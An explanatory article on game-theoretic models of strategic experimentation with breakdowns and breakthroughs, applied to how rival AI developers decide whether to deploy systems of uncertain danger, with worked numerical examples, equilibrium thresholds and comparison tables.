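# Strategic experimentation with breakdowns and the AI race

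## What is strategic experimentation, and what does it have to do with an AI race?

Strategic experimentation is a branch of game theory about parties who learn by trying things and by watching one another. Each party repeatedly chooses between an option whose payoff it knows and one whose payoff it can discover only through use, and each sees at least some of the results of the others' trials. The economists who developed the theory had in mind firms that adopt new equipment or pursue uncertain research. More recently, several economists have applied it, together with related models of races, to the companies that build artificial intelligence. Nobody knows how dangerous the most advanced AI systems are, and part of the answer may come only from building and using them. A developer can learn from a rival's accidents as well as from its own.

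### One developer, two options

We start with a single developer, which has two options. The safe option is to hold back and keep selling what it already has, for a known payoff. The risky option is to develop or deploy a new technology that is either sound or dangerous. A sound technology gives a higher payoff than holding back. A dangerous one occasionally causes harmful events, called breakdowns, and the losses from them make it worse for the developer than holding back. The developer assigns probability p to the technology being dangerous.

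Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. *Bandit Problems* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2008) describes the trade-off as one between exploration, which means trying each machine to find the best, and exploitation, which means playing the machine that looks best so far.

The version with harmful events comes from Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015). In their model, breakdowns arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the expected number per year for each developer using the risky option. With λ = 0.5, a dangerous technology breaks down once every two years on average, and the chance of a breakdown next month does not depend on how long ago the last one happened. In the simplest case, a sound technology never breaks down, so a single breakdown is conclusive proof that the technology is dangerous.

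Suppose the new technology earns one unit a year more than holding back, and a breakdown costs four units. The expected loss from breakdowns is then 0.5 × 4 × p, or 2p a year, so a developer that considered only the present would use the technology whenever p was below one half. A developer that looks ahead will also use it at somewhat higher values of p, because it can quit if a breakdown reveals that the technology is dangerous, and it keeps the higher earnings permanently if the technology is sound. It therefore accepts an expected net loss for a while to find out which is true, but stops if p rises above some cutoff.

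### What a developer learns when nothing goes wrong

Most of the time there is no breakdown, and that is evidence too. A sound technology stays quiet for t years with certainty, a dangerous one only with probability e^(−λt). Bayes' rule then gives the belief after t quiet years:

p(t) = p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

If the belief starts at p = 0.30 and λ = 0.5, then after two quiet years e^(−λt) is 0.368, the numerator is 0.110 and the denominator is 0.810, so the belief has fallen to 0.136. The denominator is also the probability the developer should have assigned at the outset to two quiet years. With the remaining probability of 0.19, a breakdown occurs and the belief jumps to 1. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.30, so a developer can expect to learn from an experiment but not, on average, to be reassured by it.

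How reassuring a quiet period is depends heavily on λ. If a dangerous technology breaks down only once in twenty years on average (λ = 0.05), two quiet years lower the belief that the technology is dangerous from 0.30 to 0.28. A quiet period is reassuring to the extent that a dangerous technology would have broken down by now. This limits how reassuring quiet periods can be for AI, since the failures that worry people most may be rare.

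Sound technologies can also have accidents, so a breakdown is inconclusive evidence that a technology is dangerous. For example, if sound technologies break down at a rate of 0.1 a year and dangerous ones at 0.5, one breakdown raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 0.30 to 0.68.

### A second developer

If a second developer uses the same technology and each can see the other's actions and their results, both learn from their combined experience. In Keller and Rady's example from aviation, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after a series of incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787. With two developers experimenting, breakdowns from a dangerous technology arrive at twice the rate, so 2λ replaces λ in the formula. Two years without a breakdown now lower the belief from 0.30 to 0.055, which would take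 a lone developer four years.

In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) identified two opposite effects of this shared learning. The results of a trial are a public good, but the burden of running it falls on one party. This creates a free-rider effect, in which a party experiments less because a rival's present trials can substitute for its own. There is also an encouragement effect, in which a party experiments more now because its results may lead others to experiment later, and it will learn from their trials in turn. Economists would call those future trials a complement to the party's own.

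Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, show at which beliefs each effect operates. Suppose that either developer, if alone, would stop at a belief of 0.80, and that the rival sticks to that rule. At 0.79 the rival is experimenting, so the other developer can hold back and learn from the rival's results. At 0.81 the rival has stopped, so the belief won't change unless the other developer experiments. If it does so briefly and nothing goes wrong, the belief falls below 0.80 and the rival resumes. That prospect can justify a trial that a lone developer would refuse. Keller and Rady find this encouragement effect even when a single breakdown is conclusive.

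### Preemption, and strategies that ignore the past

So far the rival matters only as a source of information, but in most markets it also matters who arrives first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an AI developer may have a first-mover advantage, an extra payoff from deploying before the rival. Users' prompts and corrections help improve the model, a better internal model speeds up work on the next one, and customers who have built a system into their routines find it costly to switch.

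Such an advantage encourages preemption, which means acting earlier than one would like so that a rival does not act first. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic promises in its revised safety policy to delay development and deployment as needed, but only until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. On this view, a developer can be cautious while no rival is close behind. The incentive to preempt is the opposite of the incentive to free-ride, which rewards developers for waiting.

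To predict what rivals will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Most of the work on experimentation uses Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy depends only on the current state. In the bandit models that state is the shared belief p. A developer may follow the rule "stop above 0.80", but not the rule "stop for as long as my rival has kept its promise", because two histories that lead to the same belief must lead to the same action. This restriction makes the mathematics manageable, but it rules out some strategies, above all the threat to punish a party that stops contributing. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) is about what the restriction excludes. The omission is substantial for AI developers, who know each other well and remember broken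 commitments.

### Where the models come from

The one-player problem goes back to a 1952 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins on the design of experiments, and Michael Rothschild brought it into economics in 1974 with a study of how firms learn what price to charge. Bolton and Harris circulated the many-player version as a working paper in 1993 and published it in 1999. Players in their model learn from payoffs that fluctuate continuously. In 2005, Keller, Rady and Martin Cripps replaced the fluctuations with sudden good news, and the model of breakdowns followed in 2015.

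Models of preemption come from a separate literature on the economics of patent races and technology adoption. Its foundational papers include work from the early 1980s by Jennifer Reinganum and by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. Later authors combined these race models with real options theory, which is used to value the right to postpone an irreversible investment.

A few formal models of AI races are older, but the papers that apply these tools to AI date mostly from 2025 and 2026. Choi and colleagues study two firms that decide when to release systems of unknown safety. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies a preemption game to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance.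 They name the experimentation games of Bolton and Harris and of Keller, Rady and Cripps as the closest in form to their own, but their firms already know how the risk depends on their capabilities and so have nothing to learn about the danger.

### From the model to AI development

The four models fill the same slots in different ways:

| Model | Players | Risky option | Harmful event | Aftermath |
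|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and Rady | Any number of users of one technology | Using the new equipment | A failure that costs its user a lump sum | All can switch to the safe option |
| Choi and colleagues | Two AI firms | Releasing a system before testing is complete | A catastrophe for which the firm pays only part of the cost | The firm withdraws the system |
| Tan | Two rivals, firms or states | Deploying AGI | A catastrophe whose cost falls on both | Ruin for winner and loser alike |
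| Fudenberg and Koh | Two AI firms, perhaps also the US and China | Pushing capabilities beyond what safety work can handle | A disaster that strikes both | Both firms' profits end for good |

The risky option is harder to identify for AI than for a battery. A developer trains a model, uses it internally, for instance to write code, and then releases it to the public, and it can hold back at each of these steps. Choi and colleagues treat release as the risky step. Fudenberg and Koh instead treat development as the risky step, with a more capable model raising both profit and risk. In an extension, they assume that internal capabilities earn money and create danger only when deployed, after a lag. This leaves out accidents with a model that only the developer's staff use. The choice of step also affects who learns, because everyone can observe a public release, while the developer may keep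 the results of internal use private.

Choi and colleagues sort breakdowns into three types, borrowed from the International AI Safety Report: malicious use, such as a cyberattack carried out with the model; malfunction, up to loss of control over the system; and systemic risk, as when many banks or hospitals depend on one flawed model. To fit the learning models, an event must also provide information about how dangerous the technology is. A password leak that would have happened under any technology is harmful but hardly counts as a breakdown.

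The most important distinction is between survivable and terminal breakdowns. After a survivable breakdown, the parties can still change course, and the case for experimenting rests on that ability. Choi and colleagues note in a footnote to their one-firm model that if the firm could not withdraw its system, the information gained by deploying early would be worthless. A terminal breakdown ends the game for everyone. The belief still falls by the same formula during years without a breakdown, but once one happens, nobody can use what it reveals. An aircraft manufacturer can learn from a rival's accident without being harmed, whereas a terminal breakdown harms the rival's competitors too. Real events can fall between the two, for example by bankrupting the developer responsible while its competitors carry on.

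### Where the fit is doubtful

In Keller and Rady's model, a technology is either dangerous or not, and this never changes. AI developers replace their models often, and each new model may be dangerous in ways that its predecessor was not. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and whether it is dangerous is independent of earlier models, with p = 0.30 and λ = 0.5. Six months without a breakdown lowers the belief that the model is dangerous to 0.25, but the next release returns it to 0.30, however long the industry has gone without a breakdown. Successive models do have much in common, so a clean record presumably gives some lasting reassurance, but less than it would for a single unchanging technology. Fudenberg and Koh instead let risk grow with the distance by which capabilities exceed a moving safety threshold. A pause in their model does not end the exposure at once, because existing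 systems stay dangerous until safety work catches up, whereas in the bandit models a party that switches to the safe option has no further breakdowns of its own.

Holding back also teaches an AI developer more than it would in the basic bandit, because the developer can test a system before releasing it. In Choi and colleagues' model, a test exposes an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one. With β = 0.5, a clean test lowers the believed probability that the system is unsafe from 0.30 to 0.18, as much as about seventeen months of use without a breakdown would at λ = 0.5. Better tests therefore weaken the argument that a developer must deploy a system to learn whether it is safe.

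Keller and Rady also assume that all parties face the same danger. Their risky machines are either all good or all bad, so a rival's breakdown is as informative as one's own. Choi and colleagues replace this assumption with a correlation ρ between the two firms' systems. Suppose each firm initially believes its system has a 0.30 chance of being unsafe, ρ is 0.5, and there is no testing. If the rival's system proves unsafe, a firm's belief that its own is unsafe rises to 0.65; if the rival's proves safe, it falls to 0.15. At ρ = 1 these figures are 1 and 0, and at ρ = 0 a firm learns nothing from its rival's experience. Choi and colleagues defend a positive correlation on the grounds that many AI applications derive from a small number of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. That argument is stronger for companies building on the same model than for leading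 developers who each train their own, though these too rely on similar methods. The correlation could even be negative. Hörner and Skrzypacz mention work on such cases, with the example of a disease that is either bacterial or viral, so that the failure of one treatment is good news for the other. Similarly, if two developers relied on incompatible approaches to safety, an accident at one could make the other more confident.

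## How do rivals experiment when bad news arrives as breakdowns?

The free-rider effect reduces experimentation and the encouragement effect increases it, and only a full solution of the game shows which is stronger. Keller and Rady solve the game for breakdowns, and when a single breakdown is conclusive, a few short formulas describe most of the solution.

### Costs and timing

N developers have access to the same technology. Holding back costs each of them s per unit of time, which for an AI developer would be forgone income. A sound technology costs nothing to use. A dangerous one breaks down at rate λ for each developer using it, and each breakdown costs that developer h on average. The others lose nothing, but they learn that the technology is dangerous. λh is greater than s, so using a dangerous technology is worse than holding back. All developers discount future costs at the same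 rate r and see one another's actions and breakdowns.

A developer can also put only a share k of its activity into the risky new technology, for instance by releasing a model to a fraction of its customers. Its breakdown rate and the information it produces then fall in proportion to k. Losses vary randomly in size, and developers learn nothing from the size of a loss. This is a simplification, since a severe AI accident would presumably alarm developers more than a mild one.

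Keller and Rady express total costs as the constant flow with the same present value. Holding back forever therefore costs s, and a single loss of h today counts as rh. Their numerical example has r = 1, s = 2, h = 8 and λ = 1. If developers discount at 10 per cent a year, one unit of time is ten years. A dangerous technology then breaks down once a decade for each user, and each breakdown costs as much as forty years of holding back.

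A developer that ignored the future would compare the expected loss from breakdowns, λhp = 8p, with the loss from holding back, 2. It would use the technology up to p = 0.25, which Keller and Rady call the myopic cutoff.

### What the developers would do together

If the developers act as one to minimise their average cost, they could all use the risky option until any of them has a breakdown, and then all hold back for good. If the technology is sound, which has probability 1 − p, this plan has no cost. If it is dangerous, the first breakdown comes at a random time τ. One developer then loses h, which is rh/N per developer when expressed as a flow, and every developer incurs a flow cost of s from then on. The cost per developer, discounted to the start, is e^(−rτ)(rh/N + s).

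Breakdowns arrive at rate Nλ when all N developers experiment, so the average value of e^(−rτ) is Nλ/(r + Nλ). Multiplying by the probability of danger gives the expected cost of the plan for each developer:

p · [Nλ/(r + Nλ)] · (rh/N + s) = p · λ(rh + Ns)/(r + Nλ)

The plan is better than holding back when this is less than s, which means when p is below the cooperative cutoff:

(r + Nλ)s / [(rh + Ns)λ]

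Keller and Rady prove that no other plan does better. While nothing goes wrong, the belief only falls, so a group that was right to start has no reason to stop before a breakdown.

In the example, the cutoff is 0.40 for a lone developer and 0.50 for a pair. A pair can accept more danger because two users expose it sooner, and only one of them suffers the breakdown that reveals it. With ten developers the cutoff is 0.79, and it approaches 1 as N grows, because a very large group would find out almost at once whether the technology was dangerous, with only one member suffering a breakdown. Patience also raises the cutoff. If the discount rate were a tenth as high (r = 0.1), even a lone developer would experiment up to 0.79, because a brief loss now would matter little compared with the benefit of using the technology for a long time if it turned out to be sound.

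### What one more trial is worth

A marginal comparison gives the same cutoffs. A developer expects to lose λhp − s more per unit of time by using the risky option than by holding back, or 8p − 2 in the example. In return, the trial exposes a danger at rate λp.

A lone developer that unknowingly keeps using a dangerous technology loses 5 on average, counting the eventual breakdown and the holding back that follows. Holding back at once loses it only 2, so discovering the danger saves 3, and the information from the trial is worth 3p per unit of time. When two developers are experimenting, each loses only 4 by continuing in ignorance, because the rival's trials may well expose the danger first. Discovery then saves each developer 2, and the information is worth 2p to each. For any number of developers N, the information is worth λp(λh − s)/(r + Nλ) to each.

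A lone developer stops where 3p equals 8p − 2, which is at 0.40. A pair acting as one counts the benefit to both, 4p, and stops at 0.50. A developer that cares only about itself, and whose rival is already experimenting, counts 2p and stops at one third. For N developers this last threshold is

(r + Nλ)s / {[rh + s + (N − 1)λh]λ}

The threshold with rivals is below the lone developer's cutoff because of the free-rider effect, which strengthens as the number of rivals rises. The threshold drops to 0.27 with ten developers and approaches the myopic threshold of 0.25 as more join.

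### The symmetric equilibrium

Two rivals cannot both follow the lone developer's rule in equilibrium. If one stops above 0.40, the other does best to hold back between 0.33 and 0.40 and to experiment again from 0.40 to about 0.46. Keller and Rady show that there is exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium (one in which all developers use the same strategy), and it has three zones.

Up to p = 0.33, both developers use the risky option fully in every Markov perfect equilibrium. Each finds its own trials worth running even though the rival's trials also yield information. A cooperating pair would make the same choice, so free-riding does no damage at such optimistic beliefs.

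From 0.33 to about 0.456, both use the risky option in part. If both used it fully, each would prefer to hold back and watch; if both held back, each would prefer to start, because a short quiet spell would draw the rival in. So each experiments just enough to leave the other indifferent between using the technology and not. Writing W(p) for a developer's expected cost in this zone, that share is

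k(p) = [s − W(p)] / [(N − 1)(λhp − s)]

and in the example W(p) = 8 + (1 − p)[2 ln((1 − p)/p) − 11.386]. Each developer puts 75 per cent of its activity on the risky option at p = 0.35, 29 per cent at 0.40 and 3 per cent at 0.45.

When the belief is above 0.456, both rivals hold back completely. Since neither experiments, the belief never changes again. This upper threshold is the belief at which W(p) reaches 2, the cost of holding back, and is found by solving Keller and Rady's equations numerically.

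The same equations give the thresholds for larger groups, with the other parameters as before:

| Developers | All use the risky option fully up to | All hold back from | Cooperative cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Rival developers all hold back when their belief is above roughly 0.51, no matter how many of them there are, even though a very large group that cooperated would experiment at almost any belief. Adding rivals makes developers slightly more willing to start, but it also greatly increases the opportunity to share risk that they leave unused.

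### Earlier than alone, but less than together

A lone developer would refuse the technology at p = 0.43, but two rivals would both try it a little. Neither gains by being first. Each expects that a period without breakdowns will lower the shared belief and lead the other to experiment more, which will benefit both. Keller and Rady conclude that learning from each other would be enough to make the aircraft manufacturers try the new battery sooner, even if neither wanted to preempt the other. Likewise, if two AI developers deploy systems that each would have withheld without a rival, that is consistent with a race but does not prove one.

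The rivals still experiment less than their joint interest warrants, because each bears the whole extra cost of its own trials but counts only its own share of the benefit. When p is between 0.456 and 0.50, both would gain from a joint trial, but neither will start one. At p = 0.48, for example, they hold back forever even though the technology has a 52 per cent chance of being sound. In this model, they never make the opposite mistake of using a dangerous technology indefinitely, because it will eventually break down if they keep using it, and everyone will then abandon it.

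Free-riding also slows experimentation where it does take place. If nothing goes wrong, two developers that use the technology fully bring the belief from 0.45 down to 0.33 in a quarter of a unit of time. In the symmetric equilibrium this takes about 1.3 units, or thirteen years instead of two and a half if a unit is ten years. Two rivals can even learn more slowly than a single developer. At p = 0.39, a lone developer would use the technology fully, while two rivals would use it at 36 per cent each, for a combined 71 per cent of one developer's full use (figures are rounded). Each rival is still better off than the lone developer, with an expected cost of 1.60 compared with 1.95.

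The delay is more prominent when developers are patient. With r = 0.1, two rivals start to experiment at p = 0.81, not far from the cooperative cutoff of 0.88, but they use the technology fully only when p is 0.39 or lower. At p = 0.60, their combined effort is 42 per cent of what a lone developer would put in. Patient developers have much to gain from information, but they also lose little by waiting for a rival to produce it.

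### Taking turns

Rivals can avoid some of this delay by dividing the work. Keller and Rady construct equilibria in which each developer uses only the risky option or only the safe option at any given belief. In the example with two developers, both experiment at beliefs up to 0.33, as before. Between 0.33 and about 0.483, one experiments while the other watches, and they may swap roles as the belief falls. The upper threshold of 0.483, again found by solving Keller and Rady's equations numerically, is closer to the efficient 0.50 than the symmetric equilibrium's 0.456.

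Turn-taking is better at some beliefs but not others. At p = 0.45 the average expected cost per developer is 1.87 with turns and 1.96 in the symmetric equilibrium, where the developers barely experiment. At p = 0.35 the symmetric equilibrium is better, at 1.40 compared with 1.42 for turns, because two developers each experimenting at 75 per cent produce more information than one at 100 per cent. The average costs are equal near p = 0.41. Keller and Rady prove that the symmetric equilibrium always has the lower average cost just above the range of beliefs in which everyone experiments fully.

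Turn-taking also changes who gains from free-riding. In the most unequal division of the work between two developers, A experiments alone as the belief p falls from 0.483 to about 0.436. If nothing has gone wrong by then, B takes over and experiments alone until p reaches 0.33, when A joins in again. At p = 0.46, during A's turn, A's expected cost is 1.82 and B's is 2.00, so A is better off even though it goes first, when the technology seems most dangerous. B's expected cost is the same as if nobody ever experimented.

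B gains nothing from watching A's trials. If A suffers a breakdown, B goes on holding back, as it would have done anyway. If A does not, B's turn starts when its belief leaves it indifferent between experimenting and holding back. Either way, B does no better than if it held back forever. A does benefit from free-riding on B's trials, because it will use the technology again once they have made it look safe enough. A's turn is also shorter, at 0.19 units of time compared with 0.44 for B. A has an 8 per cent chance of suffering a breakdown during its turn, and B, if its turn comes, has a 15 per cent chance.

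The unequal outcome depends on the order of the turns. Developers that swap roles more often share the costs more evenly, and in a two-developer game they still start at 0.483. With three developers, more frequent swaps can also widen the range of beliefs at which two of them experiment at once, which lowers average costs. The example suggests that, even without gaining market share, an AI developer that tests a worrying technology first may do better than the one that watches, provided that the watcher takes the next turn.

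### Why developers may refuse a small free signal

Information from outside the game can leave the players worse off. Suppose that two developers in the symmetric equilibrium believe that p is 0.40, and someone offers them a free public test. The test is equally likely to give a good result, which would lower p to 0.36, or a bad one, which would raise it to 0.44. Their expected cost is 1.65 without the test. With it, the cost is 1.45 after a good result and 1.89 after a bad one, which averages 1.67, so both would prefer not to have the test.

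A single decision-maker would never turn down free information, since it could always ignore the result, but here the test also changes how much the rival uses the technology. The rival cuts its use from 29 to 7 per cent after a bad result and raises it to 63 per cent after a good one. Its average use goes up, but the increase comes when its trials are worth less. In this zone each developer is indifferent about running its own trials, so the information from a full trial is worth exactly the extra cost of running one, 8p − 2. That is 0.88 per unit of time after a good result (p = 0.36) and 1.52 after a bad one (p = 0.44).

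The loss in this example is small, around 1 per cent of expected cost. A free test always raises expected cost when every possible result leaves the developers in the zone of partial use, and it can do so even when one result falls slightly outside. Suppose a good result would lower p from 0.40 to 0.32, where both developers use the technology fully, and a bad result, twice as likely, would raise it to 0.44. The test would then raise expected cost from 1.65 to 1.69. A test that settled the question would lower expected cost to 0.80. Watching a rival use the technology also helps on average, because a breakdown would raise p to 1. This finding therefore gives developers no general reason to avoid safety tests. It suggests only that a weak test, which shifts beliefs slightly without settling the question, can reduce how much rivals then learn by themselves.

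### Why there is a kink at the cutoff

Economists usually find this kind of cutoff through smooth pasting, the condition that the values of continuing and stopping have the same slope where they meet. This condition fails with breakdowns. A cooperating pair's expected cost is 4p until it reaches 2 at p = 0.50 and is flat from there on, so its slope drops from 4 to 0 at that point.

When the belief is slightly above 0.50, the information from a very brief trial is worthless because it cannot change any later decision. If there is a breakdown, the pair holds back, as it was already going to do. If there is none, the belief falls by a tiny amount but stays above the cutoff, so the pair still holds back. At 0.50 itself, a moment without a breakdown takes the belief into the region where the pair goes on experimenting, and the information must be worth enough to cover an extra cost that is clearly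 above zero. The value of information therefore jumps at the cutoff. The loss from a breakdown does not jump there, so the change must come from the gain the pair makes as the belief gradually falls, and that gain depends on the slope.

Whether smooth pasting holds at the cutoff depends on which way silence moves the belief. In models of good news, silence is discouraging and moves the belief across the cutoff, so smooth pasting holds. When the feared event is a breakdown, a quiet period moves the belief away from the cutoff and deeper into the region of experimentation. This matters when adapting a standard formula to AI, because imposing smooth pasting on this example would give a cutoff of 0.25, the myopic cutoff that developers would use if they placed no value on learning. Keller and Rady require only that the cost function be continuous, which gives the correct cutoff of 0.50.

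### Whether threats could close the gap

Hörner and colleagues attribute the shortfall in experimentation to the Markov restriction, under which strategies ignore past behavior. Their proofs cover related games but not the breakdowns model. They explain in their concluding comments how the argument would extend to it.

Suppose that p is just below 0.50, and the two developers have an understanding that if either holds back, the other will hold back for good. A developer that holds back would then have to experiment alone or not at all. Its belief is either 1, if there has just been a breakdown, or still close to 0.50. Both are above the lone cutoff of 0.40, so it will keep holding back. Since holding back ends all experimentation, each developer has to choose between the joint plan and no experimentation, as a cooperating pair would. At p = 0.49, the joint plan costs each of them 1.96, and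 no experimentation costs 2.

Hörner and Skrzypacz state in their survey that fully efficient equilibria of this type exist whenever the news is bad. In later work, Hörner and colleagues call this a conjecture for the breakdowns model, which is the safer wording. The threat looks weaker outside the model, because once a developer had broken the understanding, both would know they could gain by restoring it. The threat also depends on developers seeing at once when a rival holds back, which they may not be able to do if much of the testing happens in private.

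### The assumption that harm is private

These results all depend on the assumption that a breakdown harms only the developer that suffers it. Because of this assumption, a developer that holds back is perfectly safe, and the cooperative plan counts the first breakdown as a loss of only h/N per member. The assumption reasonably describes a failed product launch, a lawsuit, or a battery fire that grounds one manufacturer's aircraft. It fits poorly with an AI accident that damages public trust in the whole industry, and even worse with one that causes a catastrophe.

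Here too, "efficient" means efficient for the developers, since the cooperative cutoff counts only their costs. If each breakdown also costs outsiders an amount x, the cutoff that counts everyone's costs replaces h with h + x, and for two developers in the example it is 6/(12 + x). If x is 1.15, about a seventh of the developer's own loss, this cutoff is 0.456, the belief at which rivals in the symmetric equilibrium begin to experiment. If outsiders lose as much as the developer does, the cutoff falls to 0.30, and the rivals are then fully committed at beliefs where nobody should be using the technology. Benefits to outsiders from a sound technology would raise the cutoff again. Harm to outsiders changes only the standard for judging the developers, while harm to rival developers also changes what they do.

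## What changes when the news is good, or when one breakdown proves little?

Developers also learn from successes, and most accidents leave some doubt about whether the technology is dangerous. Both facts change the results for conclusive breakdowns, and a few reverse.

### When silence is discouraging

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study projects that may turn out to be worthless, such as a new drug or an unexplored oil field. For an AI developer, the project might be a new training method. A good project produces breakthroughs at rate λ for each developer working on it, and these earn that developer an average of g per unit of time. A bad project never produces anything. Holding back here means staying with established methods, which earns s, an amount less than g. A single breakthrough by any developer proves that the project is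 good.

Let q be the probability that the project is good. This belief is separate from p, since a method can work very well and still be dangerous. While nobody has a breakthrough, q falls by the same formula that lowers p during years without a breakdown. A lack of news now makes developers more pessimistic, and they give up if q reaches a cutoff before anyone succeeds.

For a lone developer, a trial costs s − gq per unit of time in forgone income. It succeeds at rate λq, and a success raises income from s to g permanently, which is worth (g − s)/r. The developer stops when the two are equal:

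s − gq = λq(g − s)/r, or q = rs/[rg + λ(g − s)]

With r = λ = 1, g = 3 and s = 1, the cutoff is 0.20. Two developers acting jointly count the gain from a success twice, so they continue until q falls to 0.143, and ten acting jointly would continue until it falls to 0.043. The gradual fall in q does not affect the comparison, because a developer at the cutoff is about to stop anyway.

Developers in this model always abandon a bad project eventually, but they sometimes abandon a good one too. If q starts at 0.50, a lone developer abandons a good project with probability 1/4, a cooperating pair with probability 1/6, and a group of ten with probability 1/22.

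### Why rivals stop where a lone developer would

When the developers are rivals, they lose the extra persistence of a group. Keller and colleagues show that in the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, everyone stops at the lone developer's cutoff of 0.20, no matter how many rivals there are. Starting from q = 0.50, a hundred rivals would miss a good project as often as one developer.

The encouragement effect is missing because its two conditions are not met together. A trial today must make rivals more likely to experiment later, and their later trials must be useful to the developer that ran the first one. When q is below 0.20, only a breakthrough could bring the rivals back. But a breakthrough proves that the project is good, so the developer has nothing left to learn from anyone. A developer deciding whether to run a trial therefore faces the same choice as if it were alone. With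 breakdowns, a short period without one can bring rivals in while there is still much for them to find out.

Free-riding also slows the work before it stops. Two rivals commit fully only when q is above about 0.296. At 0.25, where a lone developer would commit fully, each rival puts in 14 per cent of full effort. As q approaches 0.20, their effort shrinks so quickly that the belief never reaches 0.20.

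Taking turns helps more than it did with breakdowns. At q = 0.25, a developer's expected payoff is 1.031 alone and 1.034 with a rival in the symmetric equilibrium, so having a rival adds almost nothing. If one developer, A, runs all the remaining trials while B watches, A gets 1.031 and B gets 1.109. Their average of 1.07 is about halfway between the symmetric equilibrium and full cooperation, which yields 1.10. B does well because it can adopt the project if A succeeds. In the breakdowns model, the developer that watched at the most pessimistic beliefs gained nothing by watching.

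### Breakthroughs that leave doubt

Early success can be misleading, as when an AI training method works on small models but fails on large ones. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) let bad projects succeed too, at a lower rate than good ones. They prove that the encouragement effect then appears in every Markov perfect equilibrium. A developer's success makes its rivals more optimistic, and because the success leaves some doubt, the developer can still learn from their later trials.

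The effect can be small. Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players in which good projects succeed at rate 1 and bad ones at rate 0.2. A player alone would stop at q = 0.455, and the five rivals continue only to 0.450, even though a success at that point would raise q to 0.80, high enough for all five to commit fully. If they cooperated, they would continue until q fell to 0.27.

### Breakdowns that leave doubt

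Keller and Rady also solve the breakdowns model for the case in which even a sound technology occasionally breaks down. A dangerous technology breaks down at rate λ₁ and a sound one at the lower rate λ₀. If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, each breakdown multiplies the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), by λ₁/λ₀. If K developers use the technology fully for t units of time without a breakdown, the odds are multiplied by e^(−K(λ₁ − λ₀)t).

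With breakdown rates of 1 and 0.2, one breakdown raises p from 0.30 to 0.68. If no other breakdown follows, p returns to 0.30 after about one unit of time when two developers carry on, and after about two units when only one does. With rates of 1 and 0.8, the same breakdown raises p only to 0.35. Many AI incidents are probably weak evidence like this, because a sound system would have had them nearly as often. Developers then have to judge the danger from how often incidents occur rather than from any single incident.

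Whether a breakdown stops the developers depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose that holding back costs 2 per unit of time, a breakdown costs 4, r = 1, and breakdowns occur at rate 1 if the technology is unsound and 0.2 if it is sound. Keller and Rady give no explicit formula for the cutoff in this case, but solving their equations numerically gives 0.50 for a lone developer and 0.57 for a cooperating pair. In the symmetric equilibrium, two rivals stop between these values. If sound technologies never failed, the cutoffs would rise to 0.67 and 0.75.

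When the cooperating pair's belief is p = 0.20, a breakdown raises it to 0.56 and they carry on, but a breakdown at 0.30 makes them stop. If they started at 0.04, they would carry on even after two breakdowns in quick succession. A developer that continues after an accident may therefore be responding reasonably to a good record, but an outsider who cannot see its earlier beliefs would find it hard to tell this from recklessness.

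Most of the other results for conclusive breakdowns still hold. There is again one symmetric equilibrium with zones of full, partial and no use, and rivals still experiment at beliefs where a single player would not. In this example, a weak public test would still leave rivals worse off on average when their belief is just below the level at which they stop.

### Why a full stop is permanent

At p = 0.68, both developers in the example hold back, so the quiet use that would have brought the belief down to 0.30 never takes place. In the model, the belief drifts down at a speed of

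K(λ₁ − λ₀)p(1 − p)

and K, the total use of the technology, is now zero. There are no further breakdowns either. The belief stays at 0.68 forever, and nobody ever uses a technology that has a 32 per cent chance of being sound.

If the cooperating pair starts at p = 0.30 and the technology is sound, they have about a one in five chance of eventually abandoning it by mistake. They are certain to abandon a dangerous technology, though possibly after several breakdowns.

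If a breakdown moves two rivals from full use to partial use, they continue to learn, but more slowly. Without another breakdown, they gradually return to full use. The model can therefore explain a temporary slowdown after an accident, but not a temporary halt by everyone.

An AI company that announces a temporary pause must be relying on something outside this model, possibly testing. If a test exposes a dangerous system with probability β, as in Choi and colleagues' model, a clean result multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − β. To lower the belief from 0.68 to the lone developer's cutoff of 0.50, β must be at least 0.53. For the cooperating pair, 0.37 would be enough.

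Progress in safety could also end a pause by changing the technology itself. A repair with about a 26 per cent chance of making a dangerous system sound would lower p from 0.68 to 0.50, even if nobody could tell whether it had worked. The length of a pause then depends on how quickly testing and safety research advance, and waiting alone achieves nothing. The developers could also learn from someone who continues to use the technology, but then the pause would not be complete.

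### What threats can recover

Threats to stop experimenting might restore full efficiency in the breakdowns model, but this is only a conjecture. Hörner and colleagues calculate how much efficiency such threats can recover when the news is good or arrives continuously. In the equilibria they construct for continuous signals and inconclusive breakthroughs, the players normally all experiment until q falls to a threshold. If one of them holds back too early, they all switch to a punishment phase, in which nobody experiments unless q is very high. The punishment ends at a random time, as long as nobody departs from it. The harshest punishment leaves a player as badly off as if it were alone.

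How well this works depends on the kind of news. The table gives the values of q at which five players stop. The last two rows are examples from Hörner and colleagues, and the first row applies the formula for conclusive breakthroughs to the second row's payoffs.

| Kind of news | Acting as one | Best equilibrium with punishments | Symmetric Markov equilibrium | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive breakthroughs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
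| Inconclusive breakthroughs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.455 |
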